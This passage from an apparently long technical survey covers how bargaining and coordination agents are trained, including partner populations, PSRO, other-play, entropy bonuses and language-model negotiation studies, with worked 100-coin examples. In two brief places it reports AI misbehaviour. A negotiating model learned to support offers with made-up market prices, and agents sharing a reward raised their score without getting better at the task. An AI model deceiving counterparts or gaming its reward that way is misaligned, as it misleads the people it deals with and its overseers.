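| Fixed Qwen model | 89.7% | 79.4% | 56.3% |
| Fixed DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.4% | 88.4% | 46.2% |
| A partner that also learned | 97.4% | 92.9–94.8% | 70.6–71.9% |

The agents trained with fixed partners had the same weakness as the standard selfish agent, though less severely. They reached agreements with the partner they trained with but often failed to with copies of themselves. Training two agents together reduced the problem, but they still agreed far more often with each other than with their own copies, so some of what they learned was a convention only the two of them shared.

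### Later tests of the reward

These experiments with language models vary either the reward or the training partner, but not both as the original design did. Wang and colleagues changed the partner but did not train a fair agent on Deal or No Deal. They did give both sides a shared reward in the sales task. The proportion of customers who agreed to further contact in at least one of three calls fell from 89.6 to 38.0 percent, because the pair found ways to raise their shared score without getting better at the task.

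In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) varied the reward but always used self-play. They had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, play 500 games against itself, trained it on the conversations with above-average scores, and repeated this up to ten times. Its rate of agreement with people rose from 13.3 to 76.5 percent when the reward was its own score, and from 32.7 to 64.0 percent when the reward was the joint score. Comparing these results doesn't isolate the effect of the model's reward, because the people's objective changed too.

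Liao and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the model understanding the rules better and inventing fewer items. With the own-score reward, the model made more deals with people as training went on, but the deals themselves did not get better. A third version, which rewarded the model for its own score minus its partner's, often failed to reach a deal with people.

Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* that leading language models often give up their user's position after little resistance, so they trained a small model to hold out for more. They rewarded it for its own points, using an S-shaped curve that is steepest at a reference score. That score is the most the model could get from an efficient deal in which neither side would prefer the other's items. On Deal or No Deal, the model's average score rose from 0.583 to 0.656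 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The reward is still selfish, since more points are always better, but the curve lowers it relatively sharply when the agent falls short of a fair share. For illustration, applying the curve to the 100 coins with a reference score of 50 gives a reward of 0.36 for 40 coins and 0.50 for 50 coins. The yielding threshold rises from 20 to 29 percent, so the agent holds out against somewhat more greed even though its reward has no term for its partner's payoff.

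## Training against a diverse population of partners

A developer can also leave the agent's reward alone and change its practice partners. The selfish agents of Chawla and colleagues learned to hold out or concede depending on the one partner they trained with. To prepare an agent for strangers, developers often train it with a whole population, in four steps:

1. Create the partners. They can come from training runs with different seeds, from earlier stages of those runs, from runs with different rewards, or from simple scripts such as "always demand 60".
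2. Decide how often the agent meets each kind of partner.
3. Train the agent to earn as much as it can on average from this mixture, while the partners stay fixed.
4. Test the agent with partners it did not meet in training.

In a demand game, the second step largely determines what the agent learns. All calculations on the 100 coins below are illustrations.

### Fictitious co-play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced a simple version called fictitious co-play. They used the cooking game Overcooked, in which two cooks share the same reward for each soup they deliver. First, they trained 32 agents by self-play, each from a different seed. They saved three copies of each agent: the untrained network, the network when it reached half its final reward, and the finished network. This gave them 96 partners from 32 training runs. Agents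 from different seeds learned different conventions, such as which way to step when two cooks meet, and the earlier copies were less skilled.

They then froze the partners and trained a new agent with partners drawn at random from the pool. Since the partners could no longer learn, the new agent had to adapt to them. In population play, an older method, all the agents learn together, which encourages them to play the same way.

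The next table gives the average number of soups delivered with partners from outside the pool. The last column is for an agent that trained only with finished partners.

| Test partner | All three copies | Finished copies only |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| New self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Also varying the design of the partners' networks brought no further improvement. In an online study with 114 people, agents trained by fictitious co-play scored higher than agents trained by self-play, by population play or with an imitation of human players. The participants also preferred them as partners.

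Later work builds on this method. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a model to generate new partners, using either a simulated population or recordings of people. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies the kitchens as well as the partners and still uses fictitious co-play as a baseline.

The two cooks, however, have nothing to divide, and an agent only has to work around an unskilled partner. An untrained partner in the 100-coin game picks 40, 50 or 60 at random, so it demands 60 a third of the time. An agent that met only such partners would do best by demanding 40, so the early copies that helped so much in the cooking task could teach a bargaining agent to yield.

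### How the mix of partners sets the demand

If more than 20 percent of partners demand 60, a self-interested agent that can't tell its partners apart earns more by demanding 40 than by demanding 50. This is true whether the other partners demand 40 or 50, since a demand of 50 is compatible with both. The agent should demand 60 only if most partners demand 40. The table shows what the agent would learn from five populations.

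| Partners demanding 40 / 50 / 60 | Average from 40 | Average from 50 | Average from 60 | Learned demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% / 90% / 10% | 40 | 45 | 0 | 50 |
| 0% / 70% / 30% | 40 | 35 | 0 | 40 |
| 50% / 0% / 50% | 40 | 25 | 30 | 40 |
| One third each | 40 | 33 | 20 | 40 |
| 80% / 10% / 10% | 40 | 45 | 48 | 60 |

In the first population, the agent demands 50 and gets nothing from the 10 percent of partners who are greedy. In the second, it demands 40 from everyone, including the 70 percent of partners who would have split equally. It reaches a deal in every game, but a new partner can demand 60 and get it. The reward and the learning method are the same in both cases.

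The third population is what self-play would produce if half the runs settled on each of the two 60/40 conventions. An agent trained with it can reach a deal with either kind of partner, which an agent from a single run could not. But when two agents trained this way bargain with each other, both demand 40 and 20 coins are wasted.

Searching for unusual partners can also make a population greedier. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduces CoMeDi, a method that trains each new pair of partners to do well together but badly with those already in the pool. An extra term in the training discourages them from deliberately sabotaging strangers. In an Overcooked test with 25 people, the agent trained with these partners scored higher than an expert human partner. But if the pool for the 100-coin game contained only agents that demand 50, the same search would favour a pair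 that splits 60/40, because a demand of 60 always fails against a demand of 50. The search would add greedy partners no matter how rare they are outside training.

An agent earns fewer coins if its developer guesses the proportions of partners wrongly. If 30 percent of its real partners are greedy, an agent trained with 10 percent greedy partners averages 35 coins instead of the 40 it could have had. If the real figure is 10 percent, an agent trained with 30 percent gets 40 instead of 45. Because there are only three possible demands, no partner with a fixed demand is really new, so a held-out test should also change the proportions.

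### Recognising a partner over several rounds

If the agent meets the same partner several times and remembers the partner's demands, it can adjust its own demand to each partner. Suppose that each pair plays ten rounds and that partners never change their demands, with 30 percent demanding 60 coins and the rest demanding 50. The agent should open with 40, which always succeeds, and after seeing the partner's demand, ask for 50 from a fair partner and 40 from a greedy one. It earns 490 coins from each fair partner and 400 from each greedy one, for an average of 463, compared with 400 without memory.

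When only 10 percent of partners are greedy, the agent should open with 50 and drop to 40 if that fails. This raises its average to 486 coins, from the 450 it would get by always demanding 50. But it also makes the agent easier to exploit. A partner that always demands 60 gets nothing in the first round and 60 in each of the other nine, for a total of 540, while a partner that always demands 50 gets 500. If the agent always demanded 50, the partner demanding 60 would get nothing.

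The agent learns to give in because its training partners are frozen, so refusing them never changes what they do. The pool could also include partners that demand 60 coins at first and 50 after one failed deal. Refusing the first demand earns the agent nothing that round and 450 coins over the next nine, compared with 400 over all ten rounds if it always yields. If enough of the greedy partners behave this way, refusing becomes worthwhile.

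### Policy-space response oracles

In fictitious co-play, the developer fixes the population before the agent starts training. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced a method that builds the population as training goes on, called policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. A policy is an agent's full strategy, and the "oracle" is the training run that finds a best response. The method works as follows:

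1. Start with one policy for each player, usually one that moves at random.
2. Play all the policies against each other and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Use a rule called a meta-strategy solver to turn the table into proportions, which set how often a learner will meet each policy.
4. Train a new policy for each player as a best response to partners drawn in those proportions.
5. Add the new policies to the population and return to step 2.

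The choice of solver can determine whether the players ever find an equal split. In the 100-coin game, the best response to a random partner is 40, so the first new policy demands 40. If the solver then puts all the weight on the newest policy, later policies alternate between demanding 60 and 40 and never reach 50. If the solver instead weights all policies equally, the learner in the second round meets the random policy half the time and the policy that demands 40 the other half. Demanding 50 now earns 41.7 coins on average, while 40 and 60 both earn 40. The policy that demands 50 joins the population, and every later round produces it again.

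Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models*, propose solvers based on Nash's bargaining solution. (The paper first appeared under a title about tree search and Nash bargaining, and they revised it in March 2026.) Their solver looks for the mixture of pairings that maximises the product of the two players' gains over disagreement. The product is hard to maximise directly, so they use gradient ascent to maximise the sum of the logarithms of the gains instead. They prove that this converges if every outcome is better than disagreement for both players, a condition that two demands of 60 would break.

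They first tested the solvers on Colored Trails, a game in which two players compete to trade coloured chips with a third. They measured how far the results fell from the frontier of efficient payoffs. Solvers based on the Nash product took five of the top six places.

However, the solver chooses only the partners, and each new policy still maximises its own payoff. Suppose the population for the 100 coins starts with two scripts, one that demands 40 and one that demands 60. The product of the two sides' payoffs is highest when 60 is paired with 40 half the time and 40 with 60 the other half, which gives each side 50 on average. A learner that can't tell which script it faces meets each demand equally often, so its best response is to demand 40, and a policy that demands 50 never enters the population.

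### Over 100 negotiators and 129 people

Li and colleagues then used PSRO to train agents for Deal or No Deal. As in Li and Wellman's version, the players take turns making proposals instead of chatting, with up to ten turns in all. A player that asks for too much can ask for less on its next turn, which a strict demand game doesn't allow, so the results can't confirm the calculations on the 100 coins.

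Each agent searches ahead through possible offers and replies before it moves. A neural network trained on earlier games estimates what the items might be worth to the partner. The agent also tracks how likely the partner is to be using each policy from training, and updates these probabilities after every offer so it can adapt its play.

Li and colleagues combined 16 solvers with four ways of scoring outcomes during the search, and trained over 100 agents. They played the agents against each other and picked four: two competitive agents with the highest individual payoffs, a cooperative agent with the highest total payoff, and a fair agent with the least inequality by Fehr and Schmidt's measure.

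These names describe how the agents did against other agents and can be misleading about how they trained. For example, one of the competitive agents used an inequity-averse score in its search. The cooperative and fair agents both used the product of the two payoffs.

The fifth agent, added for comparison, learned by ordinary self-play without search. In all, 129 people played 547 games against the five agents and earned real money for each point. The averages are out of 10.

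| Agent | Person's points | Agent's points | Product score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 5.86 | 6.50 | 38.1 |
| Competitive 1 | 5.14 | 5.49 | 28.1 |
| Competitive 2 | 6.00 | 5.54 | 33.1 |
| Cooperative | 6.71 | 6.17 | 41.4 |
| Fair | 7.39 | 5.98 | 44.2 |

People reached a deal with the agents in 96.2 percent of games. In a separate set of 483 games between people, all but one ended in a deal and players averaged 6.93 points. Only pairs with the fair agent came close to that score, averaging 6.69 points per player.

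The competitive agents earned the most against other agents but the least with people. The self-play agent earned the most with people, though its lead over the cooperative agent is within the margin of error. The fair agent's games with people were the least equal, with the person ahead by 1.4 points on average. An agent that splits evenly with the other agents in its population may not do so with people.

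The experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of a varied population, because the self-play agent also lacked the search that the other four agents used. It also doesn't show how much the fair agent could lose to a partner trained to exploit it.

### Unfamiliar partners in the Concordia contest

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report on a contest that tested language-model agents with unfamiliar partners at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference. Entrants wrote the code around the underlying model, which handled tasks such as memory and calculation, but did not train the model itself, so a larger budget could not buy a stronger model.

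The agents played in five simulated settings: haggling over prices, agreeing on a pub, forming a state, organising workers and appearing on a reality show. Entrants could practise on public scenarios, but the organisers ranked the agents on new scenarios with partners the entrants had not seen. The top five agents then played each other to decide the winner.

The contest placed submitted agents with strangers that followed patterns such as naive altruism, stubbornness and cooperating only with those who cooperate. In resident mode, copies of the submitted agent formed the majority and a few strangers joined them. With the 100 coins, this could test whether a few strangers that demand 60 can profit from a group that demands 50. In visitor mode, the submitted agent joined a majority of strangers. With the coins, this could test whether an agent used to equal splits can fit in with a group that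 divides 60/40.

Some agents had moderate success in negotiation, but they struggled where they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. Smith and colleagues designed each scenario so that cooperation was the way to do well, and they scored agents by how many players cooperated. This score can show that an agent works with strangers, but it doesn't measure how they divided the gains.

### Training against one fixed opponent

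Several negotiators from 2026 trained against far less varied partners. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* trains a mid-sized Qwen model as a buyer against one fixed seller, an untrained copy of the same model. The buyer has a private budget and the seller has a private cost. The buyer's reward is the share of the gap between budget and cost that it keeps, or zero if there is no deal.

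The buyer soon learned to open with very low offers. The seller began to refuse, and for a while many talks failed. The buyer then raised its first offers a little, and more talks ended in deals. Later it went back to low openings, with more persuasive messages. On products it had not seen in training, it reached a deal 92 percent of the time and kept 84 percent of the surplus in those deals, leaving the seller 16 percent, compared with 76 percent against the untrained buyer.

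Much of this skill carried over to a stronger seller, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which the buyer had not trained against. The buyer's average reward was 0.41, compared with 0.18 when GPT-5.4 was the buyer. But this was only about half its reward against its training partner, and a quarter of the talks failed. The paper gives 0.41 as both the average reward and the buyer's share of completed deals. These figures should differ when failed talks count as zero, so it is unclear how much the seller kept. When the researchers told the original seller to refuse almost every offer, the buyer's reward dropped to 0.12.

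One sample negotiation shows why the result doesn't carry over to a demand game. The buyer had a $56 budget for a bottle of cologne that cost the seller $23.24. It opened at $10, raised its offer twice, and bought the bottle for $30. In a demand game, the $10 offer would have been its only move, and both sides would have got nothing.

Hua and colleagues also rewarded their small model only for its own results, but they tested whether its skills carried over to other games, a different question from whether they carry over to other partners. As a buyer in an online marketplace game, the model increased its average share of the surplus from 17 to 84 percent, leaving the seller at most 16 percent. Training on another price game, based on Craigslist listings, raised its marketplace share to 49 percent without any practice in the marketplace game. In the Craigslist game, the model also learned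 to support its offers with made-up market prices.

Training against one opponent can also make an agent softer. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* first trains Qwen models to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1. It then uses reinforcement learning to train them against a fixed opponent, GPT-4.1, and tests them against o3-mini, which they did not face in training. The table gives the smaller Qwen model's share of the surplus when it was the buyer and reached a deal. The seller kept the rest.

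| Stage of training | Share with GPT-4.1 | Share with o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.4% | 11.2% |
| After imitation | 40.8% | 36.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 20.4% | 11.6% |

After imitation training, the model also bargained firmly with o3-mini, and after the later training it bargained more softly. When the larger model was the seller, imitation similarly cut its agreement rate with o3-mini from 94.5 to 41.0 percent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 95.5 percent.

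Training against one fixed opponent produced a buyer that took 84 percent of the surplus, while training against another produced a buyer that took 20 percent. The studies' rewards also differed, since the second added points for correct formatting and consistent offers and gave nothing for refusing a bad deal. The second study recommends replacing the single opponent with a population of models, or with earlier versions of the model in training, as fictitious co-play does.

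## Other-play: training against relabelled copies of the agent

An agent trained with a population learns whichever demand works best against that population, so its developer has to guess how common each kind of partner will be. Other-play, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, doesn't require this guess. The agent trains with a copy of itself, as in self-play, but the program shuffles the game's arbitrary labels separately for each copy. Conventions that depend on a label, such as which player is called "first", then fail during training, but the agent can still learn strategies that don't depend on labels.

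### Symmetries and the training loop

A symmetry of a game is a relabelling that leaves its rules and payoffs unchanged. In the lever game, a match on any of the first nine levers scores 1 point and a match on the tenth scores 0.9, so swapping two of the first nine is a symmetry but swapping one of them with the tenth is not.

Let *J*(*π*₁, *π*₂) be the average reward when the two players use strategies *π*₁ and *π*₂. Self-play looks for the pair of strategies with the highest *J*. Other-play instead maximises the average of

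*J*(*π*₁, *φ*(*π*₂)),

where *φ* is a symmetry that the program draws at random, with every symmetry equally likely. The training loop works as follows:

1. At the start of each practice game, draw a random symmetry for each copy.
2. Show each copy the game under its own relabelling, and translate the action it chooses back into the real game.
3. Update the agent from the resulting reward, using any ordinary method of reinforcement learning.
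4. Draw new symmetries for the next game.

An agent that always pulls the third lever earns the full point in self-play. In other-play, its copy's "third lever" could be any of the nine, so the two match one time in nine and average 0.11. No other lever is interchangeable with the tenth, so two copies that choose it always match and earn 0.9. Over 30 seeds, other-play agents learned to pull the tenth lever and earned 0.9 both in training and with agents from other runs.

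Hu and colleagues also argue that developers should adopt other-play. If developers share no labels, any training method will produce each relabelled version of a strategy equally often. Other-play finds the strategy that scores best under this condition. So if one developer uses other-play, another can't do better with a different method. The proof assumes that both players receive the same reward, which is not true in bargaining.

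### Early results in Hanabi

The first large test used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and can give a limited number of hints about colour or rank. The highest score is 25. The five colours are interchangeable, so Hu and colleagues shuffled them. They added other-play to SAD, then a leading training method for Hanabi, and to a version of SAD with an extra task of predicting which cards were playable. They trained 12 agents with each method, using three seeds for each of four network designs.

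| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play greatly improved cross-play with almost no loss in self-play. But the prediction task alone helped even more than other-play alone, and a gap between self-play and cross-play remained when the two were combined. Shuffling the colours removes only conventions that depend on a particular colour. One other-play agent used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card, a private convention that works however the colours are labelled.

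Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play one game with an other-play agent and one with an earlier self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The two agents came from different training set-ups, so other-play may not explain the whole difference.

### Shuffling the seats in the demand game

In the 100-coin game, a demand of 60 can't be relabelled as a demand of 40, because the two pay different amounts, but the two seats are interchangeable. The original form of other-play relabels only what players see and do, so it doesn't cover swapping seats. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* extends it to symmetries that swap the players.

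Suppose an agent has learned to demand 60 in the first seat and 40 in the second. Under other-play, each copy sees the seats in a random order, so four cases are equally likely.

| First copy's view | Second copy's view | Demands | Coins received |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seat | Second seat | 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 |
| Second seat | First seat | 40 and 60 | 40 and 60 |
| First seat | First seat | 60 and 60 | 0 and 0 |
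| Second seat | Second seat | 40 and 40 | 40 and 40 |

Under the seat convention, each copy averages 35 coins. An agent that demands 50 in both seats earns 50, so other-play favours the equal split even though the reward has no term for fairness. An agent that randomly demands 40 or 60 can beat the seat convention, but it averages at most 41.7, which it reaches by demanding 40 in five-sixths of games.

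Training could still stop at that mixture. If the program trains both copies on their average payoff, any small change from the mixture lowers the score, even demanding 50 slightly more often. A developer should therefore check which demand the trained agent makes.

These figures are calculations. No published experiment appears to train agents by other-play on a demand game. Tests of language models on the game, such as those in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, measure how existing models play without training them by other-play.

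If the agent does learn to demand 50, its exploitability is zero, but it does poorly with partners from ordinary self-play. It averages only 25 coins with a partner that demands 60 in one seat and 40 in the other. Other-play works well only if the other developer also uses it or reaches the equal split some other way.

### When the players prefer different agreements

Some symmetric bargaining games, unlike the demand game, have no middle option that pays both players well. In the symmetric concert game, for example, if both players attend the same concert, the one who prefers it gets 3 and the other gets 2. Swapping the players and the concerts together leaves the game unchanged, so an agent trained by other-play can choose between "my favourite" and "my partner's favourite", but it can't rely on the names Bach and Stravinsky.

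Suppose each copy insists on its own favourite with probability *p*. The pair meets at a given player's favourite when that player insists and the other gives way, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *p*). Each player's average payoff is therefore

3*p*(1 − *p*) + 2*p*(1 − *p*) = 5*p*(1 − *p*).

This is highest when *p* is one half, and each player then averages 1.25. But a developer could do better by releasing an agent that always insists. Its partner gives way half the time, so the insistent agent averages 1.5 and its partner averages 1. If both developers do this, neither agent gets anything.

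The total is 2.5 whether one agent insists or both choose at random, so insisting would gain nothing if the players shared this total as their reward. An agent benefits from insisting only because each player keeps its own points, which is why the proof by Hu and colleagues does not apply here.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, prove a related result for games with a shared payoff. If no small change to the players' common strategy would raise the payoff, then no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. In one of their examples, two taxis each choose between a group of passengers going home and a group going to work. The team gets 2 if the taxis choose different groups and 1 if they choose the same one. If each taxi chooses by tossing a coin, the team averages 1.5, and neither taxi can raise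 that average by changing only its own strategy.

In Gemp and colleagues' solution to the concert game, each player insists 60 percent of the time. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, but each earns only 1.2. The equal split in the 100-coin game avoids this trade-off because a player who demands 60 against 50 earns nothing. If players could not demand 50, this game would have the same trade-off as the concert game. A partner that always demanded 60 against an agent playing the best mixture of 40 and 60 would average 50 coins and leave the agent with 33.3.

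Stastny and colleagues point out that a fair coin toss seen by both players solves the symmetric concert game, giving each an average payoff of 2.5. Other-play can't produce this solution on its own because heads and tails are interchangeable labels too, so the developers would still have to agree which side means Bach.

### Games with no symmetry to use

If each coin is worth only half as much to the second player, as in the earlier asymmetric example, swapping the seats changes the game. The only relabelling that preserves the game is then the one that leaves every label as it is, so other-play becomes ordinary self-play. Separate training runs can again settle on different splits, and the developers may not agree on which split is fair.

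Emmons and colleagues make such a game symmetric by choosing the agent's whole plan before it knows its role, with each role equally likely. They compare this to the "veil of ignorance" in political philosophy, where people choose rules without knowing their own position in society. But this symmetry doesn't determine which plan to choose. Suppose the roles are a buyer and a seller with different valuations. A plan to demand 60 coins as buyer and 40 as seller treats both developers alike, and so does the reverse. Swapping the players doesn't turn buyers into sellers, so other-play rules out neither plan, and agents that follow different plans will still fail to coordinate.

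The developer also has to know the game's symmetries, which is easy for two seats but harder in a complicated negotiation. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, show that characterising a game's symmetries is as hard as finding the symmetries of a network of points and lines. Even when the symmetries are known, finding an equilibrium that respects them is in general as hard as a class of problems with no known fast method. The paper gives fast methods for some special cases, including games with a very large number of known symmetries.

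### Ties that relabelling doesn't break

Two strategies can score equally well under other-play and still be incompatible. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* shows this with a two-round game in which two players each choose one of two levers. They gain a point each time their choices match and lose one each time they don't, and they see each other's first choice before making the second.

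Since the levers are interchangeable, the players have to choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can guarantee a second match by both repeating their choice or both switching. Two players who follow the same rule average half a point over the two rounds. If one repeats and the other switches, they always clash after a first match and average minus half a point. Other-play gives the two rules the same score, so different training runs can learn different ones. The paper suggests that this kind of tie may explain the gap of more than eight points between self-play and cross-play when Hu and colleagues added other-play to plain SAD.

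The same problem arises if agents play the concert game twice. After meeting once, they could return to the same concert or take turns. The average payoff over both seats is 2.5 either way, but an agent that expects to take turns will fail to meet one that expects to return.

The paper's remedy is to train several agents by other-play and choose among them with a tie-breaking function:

1. Train a number of agents from different seeds. The experiments used up to 32.
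2. Record how each agent plays, replacing names with the order in which things first appear, so that the record doesn't depend on labels.
3. Turn each record into a number with a fixed, randomly initialised neural network, and average the numbers for each agent.
4. Release the agent with the highest average.

If every developer uses the same function and trains enough agents, they should all choose compatible agents. The paper proves that an idealised version of this method is the best method to recommend to developers who share no labels. In two small lever games, the method brought cross-play scores close to the theoretical maximum.

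However, the paper argues that this remedy is unsatisfactory because the original aim was to coordinate without arbitrary agreements, and a random tie-breaking function is one. A developer could choose a function with a better justification, such as preferring to repeat a choice that worked. In the repeated concert game, fairness would favour taking turns. But some games have no sensible strategy among the tied ones. In one of the paper's lever games, one player has an extra task in the last round, and under other-play this irrelevant difference determines which player should switch levers after a mismatch.

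### Relabelling a pool of partners

Relabelling can also make a small population of training partners more varied. Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, train an agent with a fixed pool of partners but shuffle the labels in each game. They relabel only what the agent sees and does. To the agent, this looks the same as meeting a partner with a different convention, so it can learn to play with many conventions from one partner.

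They tested relabelling in a two-round game with ten levers, where the players score a point each time they pull the same lever. The training pool had five partners, each of which always pulled a different lever, and the test pool had ten, one for each lever. Without relabelling, the agent learned to recognise its five training partners in the second round and averaged 1.2 points with them, but only 0.6 with the test pool. With relabelling, it learned to copy the lever its partner had just pulled and averaged 1.1 points with both pools.

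In Hanabi, relabelling the colours raised the agent's score with unfamiliar SAD agents from 13.1 to 15.4 when it had six training partners. It made no significant difference when the partners were other-play agents, whose conventions depend little on particular colours. It lowered scores with partners that rely heavily on colour hints. Hammond and colleagues suggest that their agent had learned to avoid colour hints because an unfamiliar partner might misread them.

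In a single round of the demand game, training against a relabelled pool of fixed partners leads to a different demand from other-play. Suppose every partner in the pool demands 60 in the first seat and 40 in the second. Without relabelling, the agent learns to fit this convention. If the program shuffles the seats, the agent cannot tell which demand is coming, just as if half the partners always demanded 40 and half always demanded 60. The partners never change their demands, so the agent has to do all the adjusting and learns to demand 40. In other-play, the partner is a copy that also learns, so both can move to 50.

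### Using randomness instead of known symmetries

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, got similar results without specifying the symmetries. Developers often add a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly an agent spreads its choices, to keep it trying new moves. Forkel and colleagues made this bonus much larger, so the agent had less incentive to commit to one of several equivalent conventions. After training, they removed the randomness by having the agent always take its most likely action.

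They prove that, in games with a shared reward, a large enough bonus makes an idealised form of training reach the same strategy from any starting point, and that this strategy respects every symmetry of the game. An earlier version of the paper extended the result to training with noisy estimates and steps of ordinary size, but they found a mistake in that part and now present it only as a conjecture.

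In two-player Hanabi, increasing the entropy weight from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, while the self-play score barely changed, from 24.51 to 24.48. The best earlier cross-play result was 24.30. With three players, the same change raised cross-play from 3.57 to 24.28. The method required only a standard learning algorithm and no list of interchangeable colours.

But too much randomness can rule out a good strategy. In a small signalling game, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and the two players gain 10 points if Bob guesses which it is and lose 10 if he doesn't. Alice can signal with a light, but nothing in the game determines whether "on" means cat or dog. She can also give up points to show Bob the animal, or stop the game and gain 1 point. When showing the animal takes 3 points, the method finds this solution, which earns 7. When it takes 8, showing the animal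 still earns 2, but agents trained with enough randomness to avoid arbitrary signals stop the game instead, because Alice can't rely on a partly random Bob to guess correctly even after she shows him the animal. In Yokai, another cooperative game, cross-play scores matched self-play scores only when the bonus was so large that the agents could barely learn.

In a similar calculation for the 100 coins, each agent learns from its own coins plus the entropy bonus, and the demand it learns depends on the bonus's weight. With a weight of 10, both agents can settle on a strategy that demands 50 about two-thirds of the time, so 50 is the demand they keep after training. With a weight of 30, each agent's partner chooses close to randomly, and the most likely demand becomes 40. Two agents that always demand 40 are perfectly compatible, but they waste coins and are easy to exploit.

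### Positions and names that other-play ignores

Other-play is designed to ignore labels that don't affect the payoffs, but people often use such labels to coordinate, and language models can too. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tests copies of the same model, which might coordinate because they reason alike. It presents other-play as a way to study what coordination remains possible when agents can't rely on reasoning alike.

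*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) studies a bargaining game where labels are useful. In the Bargaining Table, a blue and an orange player each have a square on a nine-by-nine board with several discs of different values. Without communicating, both decide who should get each disc. If they agree, that player receives the disc's value. If they disagree, both lose 20 percent of it. A disc's position doesn't affect its value, but "give each disc to the nearest player" is an obvious rule.

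Aharon and colleagues described the colours, values and board positions in words to OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss models. They paired the models' choices with choices students had made in an earlier study, so the students were not reacting to the models. The table shows total points when different strategies played blue.

| Blue player | Blue's points | Student's points |
|---|---|---|
| Another student | 23.8 | 27.6 |
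| Gives each disc to the nearest player | 31.7 | 33.9 |
| GPT-oss | 29.1 | 31.7 |
| Claims every disc | 37.5 | −11.1 |

The model's results were closest to those of the nearest-player rule, and both sides did better than when two students played. But the greedy strategy earned the most for itself, because the students often conceded discs to it. Two greedy players would each lose 20.8 points. A shared sense of which disc belongs to whom can therefore produce good agreements, but it doesn't protect either player from a greedy opponent. Telling the larger GPT-oss model to maximise its own payoff didn't have the same effect as the greedy strategy, and its average fell slightly from 28.5 to 27.3.

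The experiment doesn't isolate how much the models relied on position, but a calculation shows how much position could help. Suppose there is a single disc worth 10 points. If the agents ignore colours and positions, their best other-play strategy is for each to claim the disc half the time. They then agree in half of their games and average 1.5 points each. With the nearest-player rule, they always agree, and they average 5 points each if both are equally likely to be nearer. Shuffling the positions in training would remove this useful convention, which both agents already share.

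It is hard to know which labels a partner will use, and how. In other coordination tasks, Aharon and colleagues found that models often chose the first option on a list, even though the order was random. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a version of the cat-and-dog game where showing the animal guarantees 5 points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took "light on" to mean cat, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog, and each described its own reading as natural. Pairs of different models scored well below the guaranteed 5 points.

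The wording also changed the models' choices even when the payoffs stayed the same. Renaming the signals "red" and "blue" made GPT models more likely to show the animal, while translating the game into German made one Qwen model more likely to stop the game. Newer models did not consistently do better. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the safe option more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2. Hayler and colleagues improved coordination by giving the models shared written principles.

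## Agreeing on one bargaining solution before training

Other-play gives separate developers a shared way to train, but it can't determine which split to choose when the two sides of a game differ. Developers could settle this by agreeing on a bargaining solution, a rule that uses the disagreement point and the payoffs the two sides could reach to pick one agreement. In a demand game, each agent would then demand its share under that agreement. If both developers have made the same calculation, the two demands add up to exactly the full surplus.

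Naming a rule doesn't guarantee that both developers make the same calculation. They have to settle six things:

- the rule itself;
- the feasible outcomes, including whether the agents may settle by a lottery, such as a coin toss that both can see;
- the disagreement point;
- the utility scales, meaning how to measure what each side gets from a deal and whether a point for one side counts the same as a point for the other;
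- tie-breaking, for cases where the rule picks several splits or a fraction of a coin;
- verification, so that each developer can check the other's agent and the payoffs behind its training.

Agents that follow the same rule can still fail to reach a deal if the rule doesn't specify how to round. If it gives one side 66.7 of the 100 coins and the other 33.3, and both agents round up, they demand 67 and 34, which add up to 101, so both get nothing.

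### Four rules applied to one surplus

In the symmetric 100-coin game, the usual rules all allow 50/50, so a useful example needs two sides that value coins differently. Suppose A values a share *x* of the coins at *x*, and B values the rest at √(1 − *x*). A would be equally happy with half the coins for certain or a coin toss for all of them. B is risk-averse and would accept a quarter of the coins for certain instead of the same toss. Both get zero if the talks fail. The calculations in this section, both for A and B and for the 100 coins, are illustrations.

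The four best-known rules choose as follows:

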